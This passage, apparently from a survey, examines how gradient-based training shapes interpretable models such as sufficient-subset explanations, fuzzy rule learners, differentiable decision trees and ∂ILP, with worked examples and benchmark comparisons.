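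A straight-through estimator would give each feature its own signal. The second input is m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) z_i, where m_i is 1 if feature i is selected and 0 otherwise, and z_i is the replacement. The estimator treats the threshold's derivative as 1, so the score's gradient is (x_i − z_i) times the derivative of the loss with respect to feature i of the second input. For a pixel of 0.9 with a replacement of 0 and a derivative of −0.2, the gradient is −0.18, so training raises the score.

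The experiments don't show which of these happened. When Bassan and colleagues reduced ξ almost to zero, the scores hardly changed during training and the sets stayed at 50% of the pixels, the share that random initial scores would select. This is consistent with the faithfulness loss being unable to change the scores. But they point out that a random half of a handwritten digit's pixels is probably enough to fix the prediction, and then the loss would have little to correct.

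Another test, on CIFAR-10, suggests the opposite. With the threshold at 0.9, the final sets contained 6.65% of the features. If the scores began around 0.5, some must have risen past 0.9 even though the cardinality loss pushes them down. A straight-through gradient could have raised them, but so could larger activations in the shared layers.

In either case, the second pass uses exactly the set the reader sees, so SST has no discretisation gap. However, the displayed prediction comes from the full input. SST also trains the predictor and the scores jointly, so the network could learn to predict the answer from which features were replaced. Such a set would still meet the definition of a baseline sufficient reason, which requires only that this network give the same answer.

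### What the losses stand in for

The number of selected features changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient either, and the sum of the scores replaces it. A larger sum can go with fewer selected features. Four scores of 0.49 add up to 1.96 and select nothing, while two scores of 0.51 add up to 1.02 and select two features. Lowering a score from 0.99 to 0.51 nearly halves its contribution to the sum without shortening the explanation.

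Robust training uses an attack instead of checking every input in the region. Bassan and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.12 in either direction, a range of 0.24, and used ten steps of 0.01. A pixel can therefore move at most 0.1 from its random starting point, which is less than half the range. More steps would make the attack stronger, but a failed attack never proves that no harmful input exists.

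### Results on images and text

Bassan and colleagues compared SST with three post-hoc methods applied to ordinarily trained networks. Anchors looks for a set of features that preserves the prediction under random changes. SIS searches for a small sufficient set by testing many masked inputs. Gradient search (GS) optimises a separate mask for each image. The table below shows the average set size as a percentage of the input, the percentage of sets that survived the attack, and the average time in seconds per explanation.

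| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0 / 97.5 / 0.11 | 20.9 / 86.5 / 0.8 | 20.3 / 88.9 / 119 |
| SIS | 2.4 / 98.1 / 4.3 | 0.9 / 84.6 / 195 | 0.2 / 77.3 / 262 |
| GS | 40.4 / 97.6 / 1.1 | 60.7 / 92.4 / 15 | 79.0 / 90.9 / 267 |
| SST | 1.4 / 99.3 / 0.000001 | 13.0 / 90.4 / 0.00001 | 0.5 / 80.9 / 0.0001 |

SST produces the set several orders of magnitude faster, because the network outputs it along with the prediction. Training takes longer, about 30 minutes instead of 5 on MNIST and 80 hours instead of 21 on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 0.15 points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

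SST kept an average of only 11 of the 784 pixels on MNIST, but the test there seems too easy to reveal much about these sets. GS kept 40% of the image and did no better than SIS with 2.4%, which suggests that most predictions would stay the same under changes of 0.12 even with almost no pixels fixed. SST's training also resembles adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to such changes, so part of its success may come from a more robust predictor rather than a better choice of pixels. Allowing larger changes makes the test harder. On CIFAR-10, 99% of the sets passed at ε = 0.01 but only 68% at ε = 0.5, where the sets were three times as large and accuracy was 14 points lower.

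Each set also depends on the replacement used in training. When black pixels replaced the rest of the image, 96.5% of the MNIST sets from baseline training were sufficient, compared with 46% for SIS and 16% for Anchors. The sets from baseline training contained 24% of the pixels. Only 12% of the sets from robust training were sufficient in the same test, less than for Anchors. Much of SST's advantage therefore comes from training the network on the same kind of replacement that the test uses.

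On text, SST produced larger sets. For film reviews, SST with baseline training kept 29% of the words, and 98.1% of its sets were sufficient. SIS kept only 23% of the words, and 97.9% of its sets were sufficient, but it took 15 seconds per review, compared with about a thousandth of a second for SST. On SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, 95.9% of SST's sets passed the baseline test, compared with 49% for SIS and 40% for Anchors. However, SST kept 39% of the words, while SIS kept 13% and Anchors 10%. Accuracy fell by less than one point on both tasks.

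With random replacement words, SST kept 49.7% of each review and 53.7% of each SNLI example. Both figures are close to 50%, where the selection stuck when the cardinality loss was too weak, so the scores may have had little effect on how much text SST kept. On CIFAR-10, random replacement over the full range of pixel values also gave sets of about 51% of the image, and only 16% of these sets were sufficient.

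SST thus gives sets that are often short and usually sufficient, but it guarantees neither property. It cannot guarantee the smallest set because the problem is computationally hard, and no efficient method could find that set for every network. Hardness does not rule out a guarantee of baseline sufficiency, which can be checked by running the network once on the masked input. For the probabilistic version, sampling gives a statistical guarantee. If 299 independent random replacements all preserve the prediction, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Only the robust version needs a proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

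### Running a verifier afterwards

A verifier supplies such proofs by computing a lower bound, over the whole region, on the gap between the predicted class's score and every other class's score. If the bound is above zero, no input in the region changes the prediction. Otherwise, the verifier can split the problem according to which rectifiers are active and try again, which may take exponential time.

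According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), checking one set takes a single query of this kind, but making the set minimal takes many. The standard procedure tries to release each feature in turn and keeps those it cannot safely release. VeriX, a well-known tool, makes one query per feature, according to *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025).

A set is "minimal" here if no single feature can be removed without leaving the prediction open, but a smaller set may exist. Suppose another bank approves anyone who owns a house, or who has both a job and a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. A program that first tests whether it can drop the house will drop it, because the job and the guarantor are enough for approval. It then can't drop either of those, so it returns two features, although the house alone would have been enough.

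The order of testing therefore matters, and choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which the explanation was supposed to reveal. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed order by using quickly computed bounds to release many features at once. For one digit classifier, it left an average of 122 pixels after 5.6 seconds, while VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX, left 160 after 57 seconds. FAME's sets are provably sufficient, but looser bounds can make it keep features it could have released. Running VeriX+ afterward cut the average to 114 pixels and brought the total time to 34 seconds. FAME also produced the first formal explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10.

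The exact procedure becomes much slower on larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports tests on networks trained to be easy to verify. With about 25,000 rectifiers, a standard explanation of a digit took 45 minutes and kept 248 pixels. With 230,000 rectifiers, a CIFAR-10 image took seven hours and kept 731 features. The verifier had 60 seconds per query and kept a feature whenever time ran out. The sets were therefore sufficient, but the verifier found no counterexample for any feature it kept, so it did not show that any of them were necessary.

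De Palma and colleagues propose labelling the timed-out features "unknown" and letting them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the smaller digit network, this took 10 minutes and left 255 pixels. For 160 of them, the verifier found a change that altered the prediction. The other 95 remained unknown, and the verifier had not proved that they could all vary together without altering the prediction.

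A verifier could start from SST's set instead of the whole image and test features in the order of SST's scores. Boumazouza and colleagues describe SST as complementary to their own method. Checking SST's sets may well be practical for its digit classifier, which has only 192 hidden units, but its ImageNet classifier is much larger, with 50 layers. A verifier can also confirm a set only if it is sufficient. On ImageNet, the attack alone showed that 19% of SST's sets were insufficient, and those would need more features before a verifier could confirm them.

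## If-then rules and decision trees over input features

A sufficient reason fixes some features at the exact values they have in one input. An if-then rule uses conditions, such as "balance at least 10,000 and age over 26", so a reader can also apply it to other inputs. A decision tree combines rules so that exactly one of them applies to each input.

If-then rules and decision trees both involve two kinds of discrete choice, whether a condition is true and whether it belongs to the rule. Neither choice has a useful gradient, so designers let conditions be partly true, estimate gradients through the discrete choices, or do both.

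### Logic with degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. NOT a becomes 1 − a, while AND and OR become formulas that agree with ordinary logic when all values are 0 or 1. Many formulas do this, and *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares how well they work with gradient descent.

The table applies the three best-known versions to the bank's rule from the previous section, "job AND (guarantor OR NOT debts)". Suppose a network rates "has a job" as 0.8 true, "has a guarantor" as 0.4 and "has debts" as 0.7, which makes "NOT debts" 0.3.

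| Version | a AND b | a OR b | Value of the rule | Derivatives for job, guarantor, debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.40 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.46 | 0.58, 0.56, −0.48 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 0.50 | 1, 1, −1 |

The Gödel version adjusts only the guarantor. Operators of this kind pass a gradient to at most one input, which makes learning inefficient (*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, 2024). The Łukasiewicz version adjusts all three inputs here, but it has a flat region (*logLTN*, 2023). If the value for "job" falls to 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.7 − 1 is negative, so the rule's value and all three derivatives are 0. The product version still has a gradient for every input, so rule learners often use it.

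However, the product version departs from ordinary logic, in which repeating a condition changes nothing. A condition that is 0.8 true becomes 0.64 true when a rule states it twice. The Gödel version avoids this, but its gradient is sparse. Van Krieken and colleagues found that learning improved most with mixed sets of operators that no longer satisfy the usual logical laws. They were using logic to give a network background knowledge during training, where breaking those laws matters little. It matters more in an explanation, because people will read the rule as ordinary logic.

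### Vanishing gradients in long rules

If 20 conditions are each half true, their product is 0.5^20, or about 0.000001. Its derivative with respect to any one condition is 0.5^19, about 0.000002, so gradient descent can hardly change the condition. With the Łukasiewicz AND, the derivative in this example is exactly 0, so gradient descent can't change the condition at all.

Keeping the rules short does not solve the problem, because the network must still learn which conditions to include. The Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021) introduced, gives every candidate condition j a weight w_j between 0 and 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification*, start from this formula for AND:

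∏_j [1 − w_j(1 − h_j)],

where h_j is the truth value of condition j. A condition with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect. But suppose that there are 200 candidates, half of them false for a given input, and that every weight is 0.1. The product is then 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, and the derivatives are equally small, even though no condition is firmly in the rule yet.

As a remedy, RRL applies the function P(v) = 1/(1 − log v) to the product v. For the 20 half-true conditions, this raises the value from 0.000001 to 0.067 and increases the derivative about 4,700-fold, from 0.000002 to 0.009. P leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and preserves the order of the values in between. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, RRL adds a tiny number, such as 10^−10, to each factor, so a rule with one false condition has a value of about 0.04 in the soft model instead of 0.

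*Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) uses the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR instead of products. It represents false as −1 and true as +1, and trains the network with the straight-through estimator. The minimum and maximum are the Gödel operators, but ties are common here because there are only two possible values, and the network divides the gradient equally among tied inputs. If five conditions joined by AND are false, each receives a fifth of the gradient. With a product of 0s and 1s, all five would receive zero gradient, because the derivative for each one is a product that includes the other four zeros.

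### Gradient grafting and temperature schedules

RRL also has to turn its soft weights into a rule that people can read. It does this by discretising the weights to 0 or 1, and it trains the resulting discrete model by gradient grafting. If ȳ is the output of the discrete model and ŷ the output of the soft model, the update for a weight w uses

∂L/∂ȳ · ∂ŷ/∂w.

The grafted gradient is the derivative of the loss at the discrete output multiplied by the derivative of the soft output with respect to the weights. Suppose a rule should be true for some input but includes two false conditions, each with a weight of 0.6, which rounds to 1. The discrete output ȳ is 0 instead of 1, so the derivative of the loss ½(ȳ − 1)² is −1. If AND is computed as a plain product, the derivative of the output with respect to either weight is 0 at the rounded weights, because the other condition contributes a factor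 of 0. At the soft weights it is −0.4, so the grafted gradient is +0.4 and both weights fall.

Once both weights are just below 0.5, rounding removes the two conditions. If the remaining conditions are true, the discrete rule is then correct, so the error is 0 and the updates stop, although the soft rule's value is only about 0.26. If the soft model were trained alone, the updates would continue, even though only the discrete rule is used after training. Grafting therefore leaves no discretisation gap. However, the grafted update may not be the gradient of any single function, so the usual guarantees of gradient descent do not apply.

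RRL can express a wide range of rules, including both ANDs of ORs and ORs of ANDs. Having both forms available can make a rule much shorter. Wang and colleagues give the example of (a₁ OR a₂) AND (a₃ OR a₄) and so on for n pairs, which takes 2n conditions. Rewriting it as an OR of ANDs takes n · 2^n conditions, so when n = 10 it needs 10,240 instead of 20. However, RRL's linear last layer adds up the weights of all the rules that apply, so a reader may have to consider dozens of rules to follow one prediction.

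A temperature schedule gradually turns the soft model into a hard one. Kusters, Kim and colleagues use one for their R2N network in *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (2022). Each weight is σ(u/τ), where u is a trainable number and the temperature τ falls during training. While τ is well above zero, the network's output can differ from that of the rule it encodes. Kusters and colleagues found the difference negligible at τ = 10^−4.

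Derivatives in R2N can be zero, although the R2N paper says they are all nonzero. R2N uses a weighted Łukasiewicz AND, 1 − min(Σ w_i(1 − φ_i), 1), where φ_i is the truth value of condition i. With 20 half-true conditions and weights of 0.5, the sum is 5, so the output is 0 and no gradient passes. R2N therefore depends on starting weights that keep the sum below 1 for enough of the inputs.

In R2N, differentiability also makes the explanations more expressive. Most rule learners choose from a ready-made list of conditions such as x₀ < 0.2, but R2N learns conditions that compare weighted sums of features, and trains them on the error of the whole rule. In a test where the true rule was "x₀/x₁ > 0.5 or x₄ < 0.25", R2N needed two ANDs, while the older methods RIPPER and BRCG needed 22 and 6. On the real dataset Magic, R2N reached 86% accuracy with 6 ANDs, compared with 82% with 27 for RIPPER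 and 84% with 22 for BRCG. R2N's rules are shorter, but a condition on a weighted sum of several features is harder to understand than a single threshold.

### SELOR: a new rule for each input

RRL and R2N learn a fixed set of rules for all inputs. SELOR, from *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022), generates a separate rule for each input. For one positive review of a dentist, the rule was "amazing AND relaxing AND comfortable AND enjoyable".

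SELOR replaces the last layer of an ordinary deep network. It uses the network's internal representation of the input to score every candidate condition, excludes those that are false for this input, and draws a single condition, using Gumbel-softmax in the backward pass. It then feeds this condition back in and draws the next, up to a total of four. Choosing conditions one at a time avoids having to score whole rules, which would be impractical because 5,000 words give about 26 trillion possible sets of four.

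A second network receives only the rule and predicts the label. Lee and colleagues train it beforehand on 10,000 sampled rules of each length, to estimate how many training examples satisfy a rule and what share p of them has each label. SELOR then computes the probability of a label as

(pn + β)/(n + Kβ),

where n is the number of examples that satisfy the rule, K is the number of classes and β is a learned number. With two classes and β = 1, a rule that fits 9 out of 10 examples gets 0.83, while one that fits 900 out of 1,000 gets 0.90. Rare rules therefore count for less.

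The second network stays frozen while the rest of SELOR trains, so it can't learn a code hidden in the rules. But the part that chooses the conditions processes the whole input first. Like the selector with the three coin flips, it can compute an answer and then choose true conditions to fit it.

SELOR performed as well as the unexplained networks it started from. Its area under the precision–recall curve averaged 77.97 across five tests, compared with 77.98 for those networks. Nine people judged explanations for 50 business reviews and 50 income predictions. They rated SELOR's explanations as reasonable for 94% of the reviews and 91% of the income predictions, compared with 34% and 46% for SENN and 90% and 43% for LIME. Lee and colleagues showed the explanations as lists of features, so the study tested the choice of features more than the logical form.

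The reader can also change the model without retraining it. When Lee and colleagues noticed that many rules for positive reviews contained "vegas", they removed the word from the candidates. The network often used a more meaningful word instead, such as "worth". But in one review with no clear sign of sentiment, it made a wrong prediction after the change.

SELOR's rules are much more limited than logical rules in general. By default, they join conditions only with AND, and a condition on text can test only whether one of the 5,000 most frequent words is present. Numerical conditions use the quartiles of each feature as thresholds, so a rule can contain "age under 28" but not "age under 30".

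Differentiability accounts for little of this. Lee and colleagues chose AND to match the systems they compared with SELOR. On the reviews, OR gave nearly the same F1 (96.2 against 96.3), an order-sensitive AND gave 96.9, and negating half the conditions gave 94.5. The fixed list of conditions is a more serious restriction, since no gradient can move a threshold or create a condition. Lee and colleagues believe the conditions could also be learned with around 100 candidates. SELOR also can't generalise from words to kinds of words. "Awesome AND tasty" applies to only 0.37% of inputs, and a rule about positive words in general would cover far more.

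### Why soft trees are hard to read

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a small example tree for credit applications. Applicants who already have a loan get no further credit. Of the rest, those with a balance below 10,354.5 are also refused, and those above it get credit only if they are older than 26.5. Like the hard gate, these thresholds get no gradient.

A soft tree sends every input down both branches at every node, with weights that add up to 1. An applicant with a balance just above the threshold might go 60% down one branch and 40% down the other. The weight of a leaf is the product of the weights along its path, and the prediction is the weighted average of all the leaves' outputs. Every threshold now has a gradient, but no single path accounts for the whole prediction.

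Suppose each node in a soft decision tree gives its likelier branch a weight of 0.8. At depth 3, the likeliest path carries 0.8³ = 51% of the total weight. At depth 5, it carries 33%, and the other 31 leaves share the remaining 67%. If the likeliest path ends in "approve" and all the other leaves in "reject", the tree of depth 3 approves the application, while the tree of depth 5 rejects it. A reader who saw only the likeliest path in the deeper tree would see an explanation for approval, even though the tree predicted rejection. For that path to carry 90% of the weight at depth 5, each node would have to give its likelier branch a weight of about 0.98, and gates that sharp have weak gradients.

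The choice of feature at each node is also discrete. Soft trees usually avoid this choice by testing a weighted sum of all the features, so the reader gets a formula instead of a condition on one feature, such as "balance at least 10,354.5".

Deep neural decision trees keep one feature per test but create a leaf for every combination of the features' ranges. With one threshold per feature, 12 features produce 4,096 leaves, which is about the practical limit. The trees also can't test the same feature twice on one path with different thresholds. Both restrictions come from this construction, and other differentiable trees avoid them.

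### Training hard trees with straight-through gradients

*GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) keeps the tree hard during training. Each node stores a score and a separate threshold for every feature. In the forward pass, the node tests only the feature with the highest score and rounds the result to 0 or 1. In the backward pass, the straight-through estimator treats both hard steps as the identity so that gradients can pass through them. To reduce the mismatch between the two passes, GradTree applies entmax, a relative of softmax that can give weights of exactly zero, before picking the highest score.

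GradTree always uses an ordinary tree with one feature per test, so there is no discretisation gap. But the number of parameters grows quickly. With 20 features and a depth of 5, the 31 nodes need 1,240 scores and thresholds. GradTree also starts with a complete tree of a fixed depth, so a designer can't simply let one branch grow much deeper than the others.

The mismatch between the forward and backward passes affects learning instead. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) criticizes straight-through gradients in trees because they come from every leaf, including leaves far from the one the input reached. Considering a leaf one decision away makes sense, since a small change could send the input there, but gradients from distant leaves also alter the tests throughout the tree. The paper argues that this makes training unstable and leads to worse solutions.

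Entmax seems to reduce the harm. On 22 binary classification datasets, GradTree averaged an F1 of 0.77 with entmax and straight-through gradients, 0.76 with a temperature schedule, and only 0.57 with straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

### How large the discretisation gap can be

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap by comparing SYMPOL with soft trees hardened after training. SYMPOL uses GradTree to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

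| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | SYMPOL | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |
| Driving up a hill | −4 | −10 | 94 | 95 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −310 | −1343 | −323 | −191 |

The trained soft tree balances the pole perfectly, but the hardened version that a person would read earns only about a quarter as much reward.

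To compare tasks with different scales, the paper uses Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results, and it counts anything above 0.8 as large. Between the trained model and the final one, d was 3.13 for hardened soft trees, 0.04 for soft trees left soft, and −0.02 for SYMPOL. It was also large for ordinary networks that the researchers turned into trees after training, at 3.45 for trees of depth 5 and 2.53 for depth 8. So a large gap can appear without any soft tree, whenever the model people read is not the one that was trained.

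Hardening changed both the soft branching and the weighted sums of features at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed to the drop in performance. The size of the drop also depends on the task. Average reward fell from 0.954 to 0.932 in one grid world, but from 0.953 to 0.381 in another, where the agent has to cross lava through a gap.

Even with the gap removed, a readable model can still perform much worse than an ordinary network. SYMPOL scored −57 at landing the spacecraft, compared with 241 for the ordinary network. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes and tested one feature at a time, which may be too simple for that task. A soft tree scored even lower, at −124, so hard decisions alone can't explain the difference.

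A faithful tree can reveal faults in a model that scores well. SYMPOL solved a grid task in which the goal was always in the same corner, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained it with random positions, and it learned to look for the goal.

### Trees and rules learned without gradients

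Ordinary tree learners don't need gradients. CART, the standard greedy method, chooses the best split at the top, then the best split in each branch, and never revises its choices. Optimal methods such as DL8.5 search for the best tree within set limits, and genetic methods combine and alter a population of trees. The GradTree paper compared all of these on 22 datasets with two classes and 14 with more. The F1 scores below are averaged over the datasets, and tree sizes are node counts after pruning.

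| Method | F1, two classes | F1, more classes | Tree size, two / more classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradTree | 0.77 | 0.70 | 54 / 86 |
| CART (greedy) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 67 / 76 |
| DL8.5 (optimal) | 0.72 | 0.63, without one dataset | 28 / 29 |
| Genetic search | 0.67 | 0.55 | 7 / 20 |

GradTree was the best method on 13 of the 22 two-class datasets, and CART on 6. CART did badly at predicting one-year survival after a heart attack, with an F1 of 0.56 against GradTree's 0.66. It greedily started with the split that looked best on its own, whereas GradTree first separated the patients by another feature and then used different thresholds for the two groups. On datasets with more than two classes, CART was usually better. Marton and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of parameters GradTree has to train. CART also took less than a second per dataset, while GradTree averaged 35 seconds.

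The trees DL8.5 finds are optimal only for the training data and within limits on depth and feature values. It was practical only up to a depth of 4 and needed numerical features divided into five ranges. On two-class data, its F1 was 0.20 lower in testing than in training, compared with 0.18 for CART and 0.05 for GradTree. On one dataset, it found no tree within an hour. Its results therefore reflect both the difficulty of the search and a tendency to overfit.

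*Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025), a larger study that compares rule sets, introduces the Fuzzy Rule-based Reasoner (FRR), which lets the user limit the number and length of the rules. Its conditions use the words "low", "medium" and "high", as in "if glucose level is high, predict diabetes". By default, the highest-scoring rule alone determines the prediction. An additive version sums the scores of all the rules.

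FRR makes discrete choices about the conditions, their number and the winning rule, and it trains these choices with gradient estimators. A shortcut from the conditions to the rule's output strengthens the gradient early in training and fades to nothing by the end. This shortcut raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.9%. It also made the choice of estimator matter much less, and all the combinations the paper reports with the shortcut had accuracies between 76.0% and 76.9%.

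The table gives averages over 40 datasets.

| Method | Uses gradients | Accuracy (%) | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRR | Yes | 76.9 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| FRR, additive | Yes | 78.0 | 32.3 | 1.3 |
| RRL | Yes | 82.3 | 99.9 | 8.4 |
| Genetic search | No | 70.5 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| CART | No | 80.7 | 39.8 | 5.8 |
| C4.5, another greedy tree learner | No | 76.9 | 131.9 | 8.1 |

The genetic search fitted an equivalent fuzzy classifier, so comparing it with FRR is the most direct test of gradient training. FRR was 6.4 points more accurate. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues describe FRR's rule sets as less complex, but multiplying the averages gives about 27 conditions per set for FRR and 16 for the genetic search. Some of FRR's gain in accuracy may therefore come from its larger rule sets.

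Training with gradients gave no consistent advantage over building trees greedily. CART, with about 230 conditions in total, was 3.8 points more accurate than FRR. RRL was 1.7 points more accurate than CART but used about 840 conditions. C4.5 matched FRR's accuracy with about 40 times as many conditions. Most of the variation in length comes from how strictly each designer limited the rules, and a gradient-trained model can be very short or very long.

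The three-word vocabulary does not seem to have held back FRR's accuracy, though Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues suspect it did. In their own test, an ordinary neural network that received only the degrees to which each feature was "low", "medium" or "high" reached 83.3% accuracy, slightly more than the 82.8% of a network that received the original numbers. The vocabulary therefore preserved nearly all the useful information, and FRR must have lost accuracy through its short rules, its training or both.

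## Rules about relations between objects

The rules in the previous section test the features of a single input, such as one applicant's age and balance. They can't define "grandparent", because that depends on how three people are related. Inductive logic programming (ILP) uses examples to learn rules about relations.

In these rules, constants such as ann, bob and cal name particular objects. A predicate names a property or relation, so parent(ann, bob) means that Ann is a parent of Bob. Capital letters are variables, which stand for any object. A predicate together with its arguments is an atom, and a clause is an if-then rule made of atoms:

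grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).

The conclusion on the left is the head, and the conditions on the right are the body. The clause applies if at least one Z meets both conditions. It doesn't mention specific people, so it applies equally to families that were not in the training data.

Forward chaining starts from known facts and applies the clauses again and again. From parent(ann, bob) and parent(bob, cal), one step gives grandparent(ann, cal). Some clauses are recursive, which means that the head's predicate also appears in the body:

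ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y)
ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).

Each further step then reaches one more generation, so two short clauses cover family trees of any depth.

### How ∂ILP learns a clause

In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) made this process trainable by gradient descent. Their system, ∂ILP, keeps every candidate clause partly in use during training and gradually shifts weight towards the ones that work.

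The user supplies a template that lists the predicates to learn, including any helper predicates, and allows two clauses for each. For each clause, the template sets the number of extra variables, such as Z, and whether the body may use learned predicates. It also sets the number of inference steps. The program then generates every clause that fits the template. In one of the paper's examples, which amounts to learning "ancestor" from "parent", the first clause has 8 candidates and the second has 58, which makes 464 possible pairs. Each pair has a trainable weight, and a softmax turns the weights into probabilities.

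∂ILP uses the product version of fuzzy AND, so if parent(ann, bob) is 0.9 true and parent(bob, cal) is 0.8 true, the grandparent clause gives 0.72 for Z = bob. ∂ILP then takes the highest result over all possible Z. For each pair of clauses, it takes the higher of the two clauses' results, then averages the results of all pairs, weighted by the pairs' probabilities. If the right pair has a probability of 0.6 and all the others give 0, the average is 0.6 × 0.72 ≈ 0.43.

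∂ILP combines this new value y with the atom's old value x using the product version of OR, x + y − xy, and repeats the whole step the number of times set in the template. The loss compares the final value with the label, and its gradient flows back through all the steps to the weights of the pairs. After training, the explanation is the set of clauses with a probability above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette call arbitrary. On error-free data, runs that avoid poor local minima put all the probability on a single choice, so reading off the clauses loses no information.

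The merging formula counts the same evidence again at every step, so the 0.43 becomes 0.68 after two steps and 0.82 after three without any new evidence. Keeping the higher of x and y would avoid this, but Evans and Grefenstette found that it hindered the gradient. Averaged over their 20 test tasks, 77% of runs succeeded with the maximum and 84% with the formula. Differentiability therefore makes the soft inference slightly different from the logic a reader would apply to the same clauses.

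### Where the restrictions come from

∂ILP can express far less than logic programming in general. Evans and Grefenstette give a reason for each main restriction:

| Restriction | Reason | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two atoms in each body | A uniform size suits the matrix calculation | Invent helper predicates |
| At most two arguments per predicate | Memory | None in ∂ILP |
| No function symbols, which build new objects from old ones | Forward chaining always ends | Store lists and numbers as facts about a fixed set of objects |
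| No constants in clauses | Fewer candidates | Add a predicate such as "zero", true only of 0 |
| Template fixed in advance | Fewer programs to search | Try many templates, at great computing cost |

None of these reasons is a missing gradient. The two-atom limit, for instance, rules out the most direct definition of a great-grandparent, which needs three atoms:

great(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, W), parent(W, Y).

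∂ILP has to split it in two and invent "grandparent" as a helper:

great(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), grandparent(Z, Y)
grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).

The direct clause has four variables, so with 100 people there are 100⁴, or a hundred million, combinations to check. Each shorter clause has three variables and so a million combinations. Splitting the rule greatly reduces the computation, but the user has to allow for a helper in the template, and the helper adds its own candidate clauses.

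Even short clauses quickly use up memory. By the paper's formula, the largest part of the calculation stores 3 × n × C × K numbers, where n is the number of atoms about particular objects, C is the number of constants and K is the number of clause pairs. For learning "ancestor" from "parent" among 100 people, n is 20,001 and K is 464, so this part stores 2.8 billion numbers, or about 11 gigabytes. With 10 people, it stores 2.8 million. Evans and Grefenstette therefore tested only problems with small training sets.

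∂ILP has a memory problem because it holds all the candidate clauses at once. A symbolic learner can test a clause and discard it, but ∂ILP must calculate the results of every candidate at every step to give each one a derivative.

Gradient descent also increased the memory needed. Evans and Grefenstette first gave each clause its own weight, which would need 8 + 58 = 66 weights for "ancestor". This version used much less memory, but it could not escape local minima on harder tasks, because the results of two clauses for the same predicate overwrote each other. They moved "with reluctance" to weighting pairs of clauses, which needs 464 weights for "ancestor".

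### What the gradients bought

A traditional ILP system looks for clauses that fit every example, so a single wrong label can prevent it from finding the intended rule. ∂ILP minimises a loss, so it need not fit every example. When Evans and Grefenstette mislabelled 10% of the examples, the test error was 0.000 on four of six tasks, and 0.005 and 0.065 on the other two. With 20% mislabelled, the errors ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

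This tolerance of noise comes from allowing some examples to be wrong, which a search without gradients can also do. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) notes that later extensions of symbolic learners have reduced their problems with noise.

Gradients have a more distinctive advantage with images. In one test, ∂ILP received two pictures of handwritten digits and had to learn to tell whether the left number was smaller. An image classifier supplied the probability of each digit, and ∂ILP learned a recursive "less than" rule from these probabilities. It still worked when training left out 70% of the possible pairs of numbers, while an ordinary network got steadily worse as more pairs were missing. Even if the network's training included 2 < 3 and 3 < 4, it had no rule for deriving 2 < 4 from them.

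However, Evans and Grefenstette had trained the classifier beforehand on digit labels, and they kept it fixed. The gradient trained only the rules.

In further experiments, ∂ILP also learned how to map the classifier's last hidden layer to digits. When the task was to recognise a predecessor, it learned to map an image of n to 9 − n, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. It could then use the "successor" relation directly. The rule was correct under this mapping, but a reader who took "8" to mean the digit 8 would misunderstand it. The labels did not determine what the symbols should mean, so end-to-end training made the explanation less readable without making any prediction wrong.

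Training is also unreliable on hard problems. In the game of Fizz-Buzz, players say "Fizz" at multiples of 3. ∂ILP learned a correct rule for this from the numbers 0 to 6, and the rule holds for numbers of any size, but only 10% of runs found it. Evans and Grefenstette suggest training many times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. This is reasonable here because the clauses contain no constants and so can't just list the examples.

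### Symbolic learners and separate solvers

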